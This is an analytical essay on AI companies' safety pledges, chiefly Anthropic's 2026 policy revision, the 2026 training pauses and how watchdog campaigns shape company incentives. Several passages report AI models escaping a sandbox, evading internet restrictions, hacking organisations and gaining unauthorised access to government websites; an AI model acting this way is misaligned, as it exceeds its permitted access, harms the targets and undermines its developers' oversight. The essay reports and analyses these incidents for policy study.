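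The pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then also press the American government to regulate.

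The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was unconditional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version.

Anthropic's rules worked while they were manageable to follow. By May 2025 the company could no longer show that its newest models were unlikely to help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky, an Anthropic insider, believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around safeguards. The work involved many departments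 with other priorities, and a senior officer could remind them that the company had publicly set this goal. Staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard also knew that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next report. These pressures are what Johnston meant by bureaucratic lock-in.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

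| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Anthropic pauses development and release | Anthropic explains publicly whether the benefits justify the risks, and promises to delay only in two situations |
| The existing ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic keeps them in place | Anthropic maintains or improves them |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed hackers | Anthropic must do this once its models are dangerous enough | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
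| A model that could do the job of a junior Anthropic researcher | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No requirement at this level |
| Future safeguards | Stricter levels, which Anthropic left largely undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific but non-binding goals |
| Reports on risk | Separate reports on abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
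| Outside review | Advice from experts | An independent review, required only if a model is extremely capable and the public report leaves out important information |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. It will delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise would apply if Anthropic were level with one careful rival and one careless one. That is probably the most likely kind of race, and the one in which outsiders would most want Anthropic to be bound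 by a promise to delay.

### Why did Anthropic change the policy?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. When it dropped the pledge, Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely.

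Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the change, gives further reasons. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alert governments and other developers to the danger, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also cited a RAND report which found that the strongest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

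If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold for biological weapons or AI research, Karnofsky says, people expected its policy to require security that the company could not achieve in time without pausing, potentially for years. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

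Outsiders cannot check that last claim, but the admission of pressure is credible because it reflects badly on his employer. It also adds to the incentive gradient model. When a company decides for itself whether a burdensome promise now applies, competition can distort that decision long before anyone changes the promise's wording. A watchdog that only compares successive versions of a framework would miss this.

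Karnofsky denies that the change was simply a retreat under commercial pressure. He says the old rules pulled staff towards security goals they could not reach and away from smaller improvements that would have reduced more risk. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, with embarrassment and poor performance reviews as the penalty for missing them. He also considered keeping the pledge until Anthropic had to use its exception, but he feared this would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient and nobody would be alarmed.

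He had been arguing for the change since February 2025, and called the process "very long and effortful". The difficulty delayed the change by about a year. So public promises can be hard to abandon, even for a senior employee who thinks they do harm.

### What did dropping the pledge cost Anthropic?

Reactions in February were critical but mixed. One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for the lack of government regulation. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning, while a report admitting to high risk would cause less alarm, and they worried that other developers would use Anthropic's example as an excuse. They came to see the change more favourably, particularly because they thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports would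 make the company more open. They had also already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. But they pointed out that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation than it had done.

Anthropic faced little legal risk because it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 just before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, that framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises remained in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could change more freely. Legal liability was one of Johnston's reasons promises might last, but Anthropic had largely avoided it in advance.

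The most public criticism came nine months later, just before Anthropic's stock market listing. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while presenting itself as the safe developer. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and that they also objected to the loss of the pause pledge. More than 1,000 people eventually signed.

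The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the largest initial share sale on record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Investors might have paid more without the criticism, but nothing suggests that they did much to punish the company for breaking a safety promise. Criticism from safety organisations had been fairly muted until then. In *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety blames this on money, claiming that Anthropic's leaders fund most of the field and that researchers fear losing grants or jobs. The nonprofit was promoting its own campaign against Anthropic at the time, so it may have exaggerated the company's influence.

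Anthropic did lose some goodwill among people it might want to hire. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, complaining that it had brought the industry closer to self-improving AI. The loss of goodwill is therefore hard to attribute to the policy change, and it would have to be very large to hurt Anthropic more than a pause lasting years.

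Anthropic has kept at least one of the more modest promises that replaced the pledge. It gave itself until January 2027 to build an automated system that was as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic graded the result itself, and the goal did not require it to give up any revenue.

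### Other promises that gave way

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had widened its exception six months earlier, so the two companies with the best-known frameworks could now both loosen their promises in response to a less careful developer.

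The clause seems to have done OpenAI little harm beyond drawing some criticism, and the company does not appear to have used it. When The Midas Project challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied instead on ambiguous wording in its framework. Its defence depended on the model being unable to work independently over long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure this ability.

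In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who were two of OpenAI's best-known researchers, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who went to Anthropic, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%. Outsiders learned of the shortfall from people who had worked at OpenAI. They could not have found it themselves because they did not know how much computing power the company had or who was using it.

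xAI made a much more precise promise and broke it within a week, by Gallagher's account. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. It then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it can act as an agent. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The precise limit made the breach easy to see, and may have given xAI a reason to get its next model just under the line, but it did not stop the release.

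### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always win, since at least one leading developer stopped training in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its own models had hacked three organisations.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. The company cited security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. Axios reported a two-week pause.

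Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) also links this pause to the July incidents. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. The reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old work. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

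OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the pause followed several security failures. In one, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In another, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

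These decisions count against the view that developers give way only when they have little to lose. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and new features and models bring in revenue. But the pause may have cost less than it seems, because OpenAI was so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that short of capacity loses less by pausing training if it can use the same chips to serve paying customers.

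The pauses also lasted weeks, while Karnofsky thought the old pledge might have required years. In February he had written that he did not believe a safety framework would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic's first pause is consistent with that, since the company had dropped its pause rule about six months earlier and the rule cannot have caused the pause.

### What made the companies stop?

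The incidents are the strongest explanation for the pauses. Each pause that summer came within weeks of an incident, and the companies gave security failures as their reason. Besides affecting a company's public image, an attack by its own models shows managers that their controls do not work, exposes the company to lawsuits from the victims and worries business customers who run the same agents on their own systems. In the incentive gradient model, such an attack raises both the private benefit of safety and the outside reward.

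But an incident may have little effect while it stays secret. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026, during a test of its cybersecurity skills. According to KTVU, Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Apart from the incidents themselves, staff probably mattered most. OpenAI's researchers were the stated reason for halting GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case of employees stopping a release. They could see test results that no watchdog had. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed asking rival companies to join a voluntary pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to resignations, former researchers' warnings that had spread widely online, and the security disclosures.

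In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a gentler form of staff pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is the chief executive of the company that benefits, and he gives no figures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

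Governments' role in the pauses is harder to judge. OpenAI's lawyers surely noticed the prospect of lawsuits and the fifteen states' demands after the Hugging Face attack. But no government is known to have ordered any of the pauses, and both companies presented them as their own decisions.

The companies did not cite watchdogs or campaigns among their reasons for pausing. These groups had spent years urging developers to be more cautious, which may have made a pause easier to imagine and defend, but nobody can measure that background influence. No watchdog's finding is known to have triggered any of the summer's pauses, although watchdogs had identified weak safeguards at the same companies months earlier.

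### Anthropic's delay in November

Campaigners can more plausibly claim to have influenced what Anthropic did next. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but said no incident had prompted them.

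Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, and it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Nolan presents the proposed wait as a response to the critics' concerns.

Much of this was under way before the protest. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap included a plan for a policy on the pace of development. Campaigners may have affected the announcement's timing or persuaded Anthropic to include the waiting period, but they are unlikely to have caused the whole change in under two weeks.

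Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help to build its successor. Anthropic's own trial lasts between a sixth and a quarter as long. A company that puts itself at a disadvantage by waiting alone would probably choose a short wait and ask for a rule that makes its rivals wait too.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added about $85 billion to its value on paper. If investors were rewarding caution, a safety delay could more than pay for itself. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Investors might have been buying because the rumours made them think its technology was further ahead than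 they had realised.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal. It would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability, but it included no means of enforcement. Anthropic had dropped a similar rule for itself in February. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants all developers to share the same standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and Webtekno points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them from private code.

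In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same kind of access as employees. thezvi, who called this an excellent commitment, writes that both companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything employees can see, because full access is expensive and annoying and could expose trade secrets.

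## Can pressure reward the wrong conduct or punish the wrong company?

Evidence from other industries suggests that pressure can reward the wrong conduct and punish the wrong company. Companies facing a boycott publish more good news about themselves, and activists are more likely to boycott companies with a reputation for responsibility. There is no clear case of an AI developer doing less safety work because of its critics, but outsiders would struggle to detect one.

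### Looking safer without being safer

Johnston, himself a campaigner, warned in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that campaigners can easily push companies "to do more to look better, rather than doing more to be better". He compared this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the wording of its goal without doing what its designers wanted.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists' standard explanation of the problem. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but not curiosity or creative thinking. Teachers have limited time, so a bonus for test scores also gives them a reason to neglect what the tests don't measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography students answers to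 a state test to improve her rating.

In their model, a worker divides time between several tasks, and an hour takes the same effort whichever task it goes to. The worker doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work, so will do that much for a fixed wage and divide the time as the employer asks. But once the employer pays extra for one task, the worker puts every hour into it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure care, and the job is worthless without it. Any bonus for finishing on time would make the builder rush and stop taking care. The owner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus, even though finishing on time is valuable.

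The earlier formula included only one kind of safety effort, so it could not produce this effect. Suppose a company can do real safety work, which brings it a benefit of 2 per unit, or visible work, such as writing reports that make the company look careful. Visible work brings no benefit until campaigners start to reward it at 3 per unit. Both kinds draw on the same staff, and a total effort of *e* costs 5*e*². Before the campaign, the company puts 0.2 into real work. Afterwards, it puts 0.3 into visible work and nothing into real work. Its total effort has risen by half, and a watchdog that saw only the visible work would think the campaign had succeeded.

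If the two kinds of work have separate staff and budgets, each with the same cost formula, real effort stays at 0.2 while visible effort rises to 0.3. Most companies are probably somewhere between these cases. We can cover all these cases by writing the cost as 5(*s*² + *v*² + 2*dsv*), where *s* is real effort, *v* is visible effort and *d* is the amount of real work that each unit of visible work displaces. A negative *d* means visible work makes real work easier.

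| Effect of each unit of visible work | Real effort before the campaign | Real effort after | Visible effort after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It displaces one unit of real work | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| It displaces half a unit | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| It has no effect on real work | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| It adds half a unit | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The same quantity determines how strongly an employer should reward the visible task. If the employer can measure that task exactly and cannot measure the other at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result comes down to:

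best reward = value of visible work − (*d* × value of real work)

Suppose a unit of visible work is worth 1 to the public and a unit of real work is worth 2. If each unit of visible work displaces a quarter of a unit of real work, the best reward for it is 0.5. If it displaces half a unit, the best reward is zero, and if it displaces more, campaigners should discourage the visible work. If each unit of visible work instead adds a quarter of a unit of real work, the best reward is 1.5, which is more than the visible work's own value.

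The best reply to the objection is therefore that some visible work requires real work. An honest company cannot publish the results of a test it has not run, so a demand for test results is also a demand for tests. A demand for a policy document is riskier, because a company can write one without testing anything. But even publishing results may take researchers away from work that nobody outside the company will see.

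Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest ways around the problem. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that rewards for the measured tasks don't tempt the second person to neglect the others. An employer who cannot measure good work can restrict the worker's other activities instead of offering a bonus. Watchdogs could ask a developer to fund its internal security separately from its public reporting, or to release nothing until an independent evaluator has finished testing. They would find the promise about releases much easier to check than the one about funding.

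Watchdogs are in a weaker position than the homeowner, because they pay no wage and cannot tell a company how to divide its time. But the fixed price works only because the builder would take some care anyway. If a developer does almost no real safety work for its own reasons, visible work has little to displace, so this objection matters most for pressure on careful companies.

#### What companies do when activists attack

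McDonnell and King studied how companies manage their image when activists call a boycott against them. They looked at 221 boycotts that activists in the United States called against publicly traded companies from 1990 to 2005. For each company, they counted press releases about its good works, such as disaster relief, support for schools and environmental programmes, in the six months before and after the boycott began.

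Among the boycotted companies, the average rose from 2.42 press releases to 3.37. Among 221 companies of similar size and reputation that had faced no boycott, it fell from 2.61 to about 2.41, so a general trend toward such announcements cannot explain the rise. Companies reacted more strongly when newspapers gave the boycott more coverage. They were drawing attention away from the boycotts, and none of the press releases issued after a boycott began mentioned it.

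The announcements may have had substance, since they were as likely as earlier ones to involve a donation, and the amounts were similar. In an earlier draft, McDonnell and King treat the announcements as real actions and argue that activists may increase the good that companies do even when the activists don't win their demand. They give the example of Walmart, which donated to local communities after protests against its new stores.

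But a donation to a local school does nothing for someone who objects to how a company treats its workers. An AI developer accused of poor testing could likewise announce a fund for medical research without improving its tests. The study supports the claim that companies work on their image when attacked, but it does not measure whether they neglected the problem that caused the boycott. The AI scorecards don't measure this kind of neglect either. They have led developers to publish more, with little sign that their models are safer. Displacement is a plausible danger, but nobody has measured it.

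### Companies that promise nothing

In an online discussion about Anthropic's commitments, one participant suggested that a watchdog keep a "wall of shame" for companies that backed away from their safety promises. The prospect of being listed would discourage companies from backing away. Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, replied that he was tracking such cases but was not "loudly proclaiming" them. He was interested in advising or even hiring someone who would.

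He also argued that a wall of shame discourages companies from making substantial promises that outsiders could prove they had broken. Yet in his view, a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any. If one developer makes ten promises and keeps seven while another makes none, a list of broken promises shows three failures for the first and none for the second.

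The participant then proposed a table with a column for each company and a row for each thing companies should do. A cell would be green if the company was doing it, orange if it had only promised to, and black if it had not even promised. The first developer would have seven green cells and three orange ones, and the second would have ten black ones. This removes the advantage of staying silent and gives full credit to a company that takes a precaution without having promised to.

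Orange marks both promises that are not yet due and promises the company has already broken. A company could turn a whole column orange by promising everything. The watchdog has to give enough credit to make promising worthwhile, while still using blame to deter companies from making promises they don't expect to keep.

Suppose a company earns a credit of *c* for keeping a promise and a penalty of *f* for breaking it, and thinks it has a probability *p* of keeping it. Leaving aside what the promise costs to carry out, making it pays only if:

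*p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

A wall of shame gives no credit for kept promises (*c* is zero), so the company should promise only what it is certain to do. If the penalty for breaking a promise is three times the reward for keeping one, the company will promise when it is more than 75% sure it can deliver. If the penalty and reward are equal, the threshold falls to 50%. With no penalty, the company gains from making any promise, even an empty one. So a watchdog that wants ambitious promises has to accept that companies will break some of them.

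Stein-Perlman called the table progress, but he thought almost all the commitments were too weak or vague to matter and differed too much to compare. He also thought companies could easily make statements about the future. He worried more that companies would keep their promises, truthfully say so, and still be unsafe than that they would clearly break them. He thought watchdogs should focus more on whether a company was on course to be safe and less on whether it complied with its own policies.

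Later events partly support his view. xAI had set a precise limit on how often its models could lie, so outsiders saw within days that it had released a model above that limit. OpenAI's promises were worded ambiguously, which gave it a defence against The Midas Project. A company comparing the two cases might conclude that it should make its promises as vague as possible.

Anthropic moved in that direction in 2026 when it replaced some firm commitments with non-binding goals, though Karnofsky says it did so for other reasons. It can now miss many of its safety goals without breaking a promise, so a list of broken promises would leave out many of its failures.

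There is less evidence that companies have chosen to promise nothing. Twelve had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, despite years of criticism of the earliest ones, and California now requires large developers to publish one. Scorecards can also cover companies that make no promises. The Seoul Tracker did not grade DeepSeek, because the company had not signed the original Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute gave it an F.

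Stein-Perlman's alternative, judging whether a company is on course to be safe, is hard to carry out because it requires information about the company's security and unreleased models. Practices that companies kept private were hard to score even on his own site. It may be best to record promises, which give outsiders something definite to check, but to count them for much less than test results.

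### Does shame fall on the wrong companies?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised a related worry in his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* The essay opens by imagining that oil companies and environmental activists belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). Alexander thought AI safety worked in much the same way, since two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies building more capable AI. People who feared the technology could instead be openly hostile to these companies, though never violent. They could press for regulation, or at least "glare a little" at a friend who took a job making AI more powerful.

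*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) summarises Alexander's objections to criticising AI companies. One is that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would develop advanced AI first. People at a careful company care what safety advocates think of them, while people at a reckless company may not even read the criticism.

Criticism could increase the danger if it slows only the more careful developer. Suppose two developers are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous new kind of AI, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one is first and 20% if the careless one is. The overall risk is then 12.5%. If criticism lowers the careful developer's chance of being first to 40%, the overall risk rises to 14%.

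To make up for the delay, criticism would have to get the careful developer to cut its own risk by three quarters, from 5% to 1.25%. Getting the careless developer to cut its risk from 20% to 17.5% would have the same effect. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a small influence over a careless company can be worth more than a large influence over a careful one.

#### A good name attracts attention

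Research on boycotts supports part of Alexander's argument. In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) found that companies that tried to build a reputable, socially responsible image became more likely to face a boycott. They suggest that such an image creates expectations, which make bad conduct more noticeable and damaging. Activists may also choose well-regarded companies because targeting them draws more public attention to the cause.

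Some campaigners say this openly. The environmental group Earth Island Institute organised a boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna because the fishing killed dolphins. McDonnell and King quote the group's director as saying that a reputation for slaughtering dolphins was the opposite of the "health-conscious and caring" image Heinz wanted. He did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce the company's revenue.

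Something similar happened to Anthropic in November 2026, when the MisAnthropic Statement singled it out for criticism even though it had the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's latest index. The signatories objected partly to Anthropic's image as the safe developer, an objection that did not apply to xAI, which had an F.

However, the companies most likely to be targeted are not necessarily the ones that change most. King's earlier study found that media attention won more concessions from companies whose reputations had already declined. Chatterji and Toffel found that companies with poor environmental ratings later cut their emissions more than others. These results suggest that pressure can work on companies with bad reputations, at least when they can improve cheaply. Neither study included companies in a race where they might lose the whole market by falling behind.

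#### Criticising the conduct instead of the company

Grace thinks people too readily assume that any finite pressure is useless against the economic incentives to build AI. She lists technologies that scientists and companies have pursued slowly or hardly at all because of concerns about safety or ethics. She writes that countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, though either might make a country more competitive and she knows of no explicit agreement between countries to hold back.

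She also describes how a norm can spread without central organisation. A few people strongly support it, others follow because they fear criticism, and some start to criticise those who don't. Such a norm can survive even if few people believe in the reasons for it. If customers, investors and recruits came to expect every developer to have its models independently tested, a reckless company would face pressure even if its managers felt no shame.

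This is the best answer to Alexander's objection, but it requires campaigners to criticize a practice wherever it occurs. They also need people a careless company cannot ignore. A chief executive who dismisses a safety report may still worry about an attorney general, an insurer or a large customer. Some of Grace's examples also depended on such power. For example, a scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison.

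A watchdog could reduce the danger by criticising the worst conduct first, even when a better-behaved company would be more likely to respond. It would probably win fewer concessions that way, so a group that needs victories to attract donors has an incentive to press the better-behaved company instead.

### Attacking a step forward

Johnston's dispute over Responsible Scaling Policies was about what critics should do when a company makes some progress but not enough. He criticised ControlAI's campaign for attacking the policies and using AI leaders' own warnings against them. He later wrote in a funding appeal for The Midas Project that ControlAI was making "strategic mistakes" that pushed companies' incentives in the wrong direction.

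One commenter on *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* mostly agreed with Johnston but tried to explain ControlAI's side. Johnston had called the leaders' quotations a "juicy" way to shock the public, but the commenter thought they might simply be the right thing to publicise. If leaders believe AI has at least a 10% chance of threatening humanity's survival within a decade or two, the commenter argued, the public has a strong claim to know. People would then ask why anyone who believed this was building AI, and the commenter thought this was a fair response to the conflict between what the leaders said and what they did.

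Johnston agreed that people should know about the risk. But he objected that this campaign was also meant to punish a particular company for publishing a policy the campaigners considered inadequate, and to turn the public and legislators against that policy. He compared the situation to a repeated game, in which each player can reward or punish what the other did last time. If campaigners want companies to care about safety, he argued, they should cooperate when a company does and punish it only when it does not.

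The commenter replied that, from ControlAI's point of view, the companies were already failing to cooperate because they were building larger and inherently unsafe models while knowing that these might wipe out humanity. On that view, a safety policy that lets a company continue building them is not a cooperative move.

The two sides therefore disagreed about what a safety framework does. Attacking one is self-defeating if it makes a company somewhat safer and leads to stronger rules, but praising one is worse if it makes a dangerous project look acceptable and legislators conclude that they don't need to act.

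Suppose a framework removes 5% of the risk, and a strong law would remove 50%. If the framework reassures legislators so much that the chance of the law falls from 30% to 15%, the expected loss is 7.5% of the risk, which is more than the 5% the framework removes. If the chance falls only to 25%, the expected loss is 2.5%, and the framework reduces risk overall.

Events since then have given each side some support. California made safety frameworks compulsory after companies had adopted them voluntarily, and the voluntary versions may have made the law easier to pass. But the law lets companies write their own frameworks, which is far from the restrictions on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause, which fits ControlAI's suspicion that such policies would not stop a company when it mattered.

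Johnston's fear that leaders would go quiet seems less justified now. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers spoke publicly about slowing AI down, and more than 1,000 employees signed Pacing the Frontier. They might have said even more if critics had not been ready to quote them, but campaigners clearly did not silence them.

#### Do radicals help moderates?

People who defend harsh campaigns often cite the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's more radical groups on its moderate ones. A radical group might make moderates look more reasonable, or it might discredit the whole movement.

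In experiments on climate and animal advocacy published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics could increase support for a movement's moderate groups, because people identified more with the moderates. A survey of 1,415 people in Britain found a similar pattern when the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with stronger support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth. The survey measured reactions to a real protest, but without an experiment's controls it is weaker evidence of cause.

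Later experiments were less consistent. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes experiments in which participants read invented newspaper articles about protests. Some articles described a completely nonviolent movement, while others included a radical group. In the first experiment, 485 people read about a campaign against a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about an American movement against fracking, and the presence of radicals instead reduced support for the radicals themselves. In the fracking experiment, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

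Willer and Feinberg had also found that extreme protest can hurt a cause. They and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People identified less with a cause after learning of protests that seemed harmful or highly disruptive, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Both results can be true. A violent protest may put people off a movement in general while making its moderate groups look better by comparison. A watchdog could therefore lose supporters but get more attention from officials who want someone reasonable to talk to.

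None of this settles the dispute between Johnston and ControlAI. In the catering and fracking experiments, radicals and moderates opposed the same thing but used different tactics. ControlAI used an ordinary tactic, advertising, to attack a reform that other safety advocates supported. The experiments also measured what members of the public thought of campaigners, not whether a company adopted a reform.

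Johnston made much the same distinction. He said he would welcome a movement in which groups used different tactics and some never praised a company. They could attack companies for building dangerous models. He objected only when they attacked an improvement, as animal rights groups had done when they dismissed cage-free eggs, a reform that cut the hours hens spent suffering by nearly 50%. His advice seems sound when the improvement is real and campaigners can verify it. When a company offers only a vague document, campaigners have a better case for withholding praise, and they can do so without demanding that the company withdraw the document.

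#### The risk of alienating staff

Johnston has a similar worry. When he sought funding for The Midas Project, he listed possible harm to relations with AI companies' staff among the strongest arguments against funding it, because campaigns could polarise employees and turn them against safety concerns. According to Grace, Alexander also argued in his essay that safety advocates' friendships with people building more capable AI helped ensure that companies took safety seriously, and that campaigning against those friends' work would be a kind of betrayal.

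A forum comment, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry, takes the opposite view. It argues that people who fear AI have been too gentle with developers' employees because many are friends, housemates or neighbours with similar interests and habits. It calls for denouncing them as "traitors to our species", including the companies' safety staff, whose work it describes as a performance.

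Stigma might make it harder for developers to hire, but it would probably most affect employees who already share the critics' concerns. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers care strongly about safety. If stigma drives out 10 of them and only 2 of the others, the share who care falls from 20% to about 11%. Alexander's objection therefore also applies to people within one company.

The loss could be serious, because researchers' concerns led OpenAI to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. But people who leave can also be useful. Former employees exposed OpenAI's exit agreements and signed the letter against its restructuring, and some might have stayed silent if they had kept their jobs.

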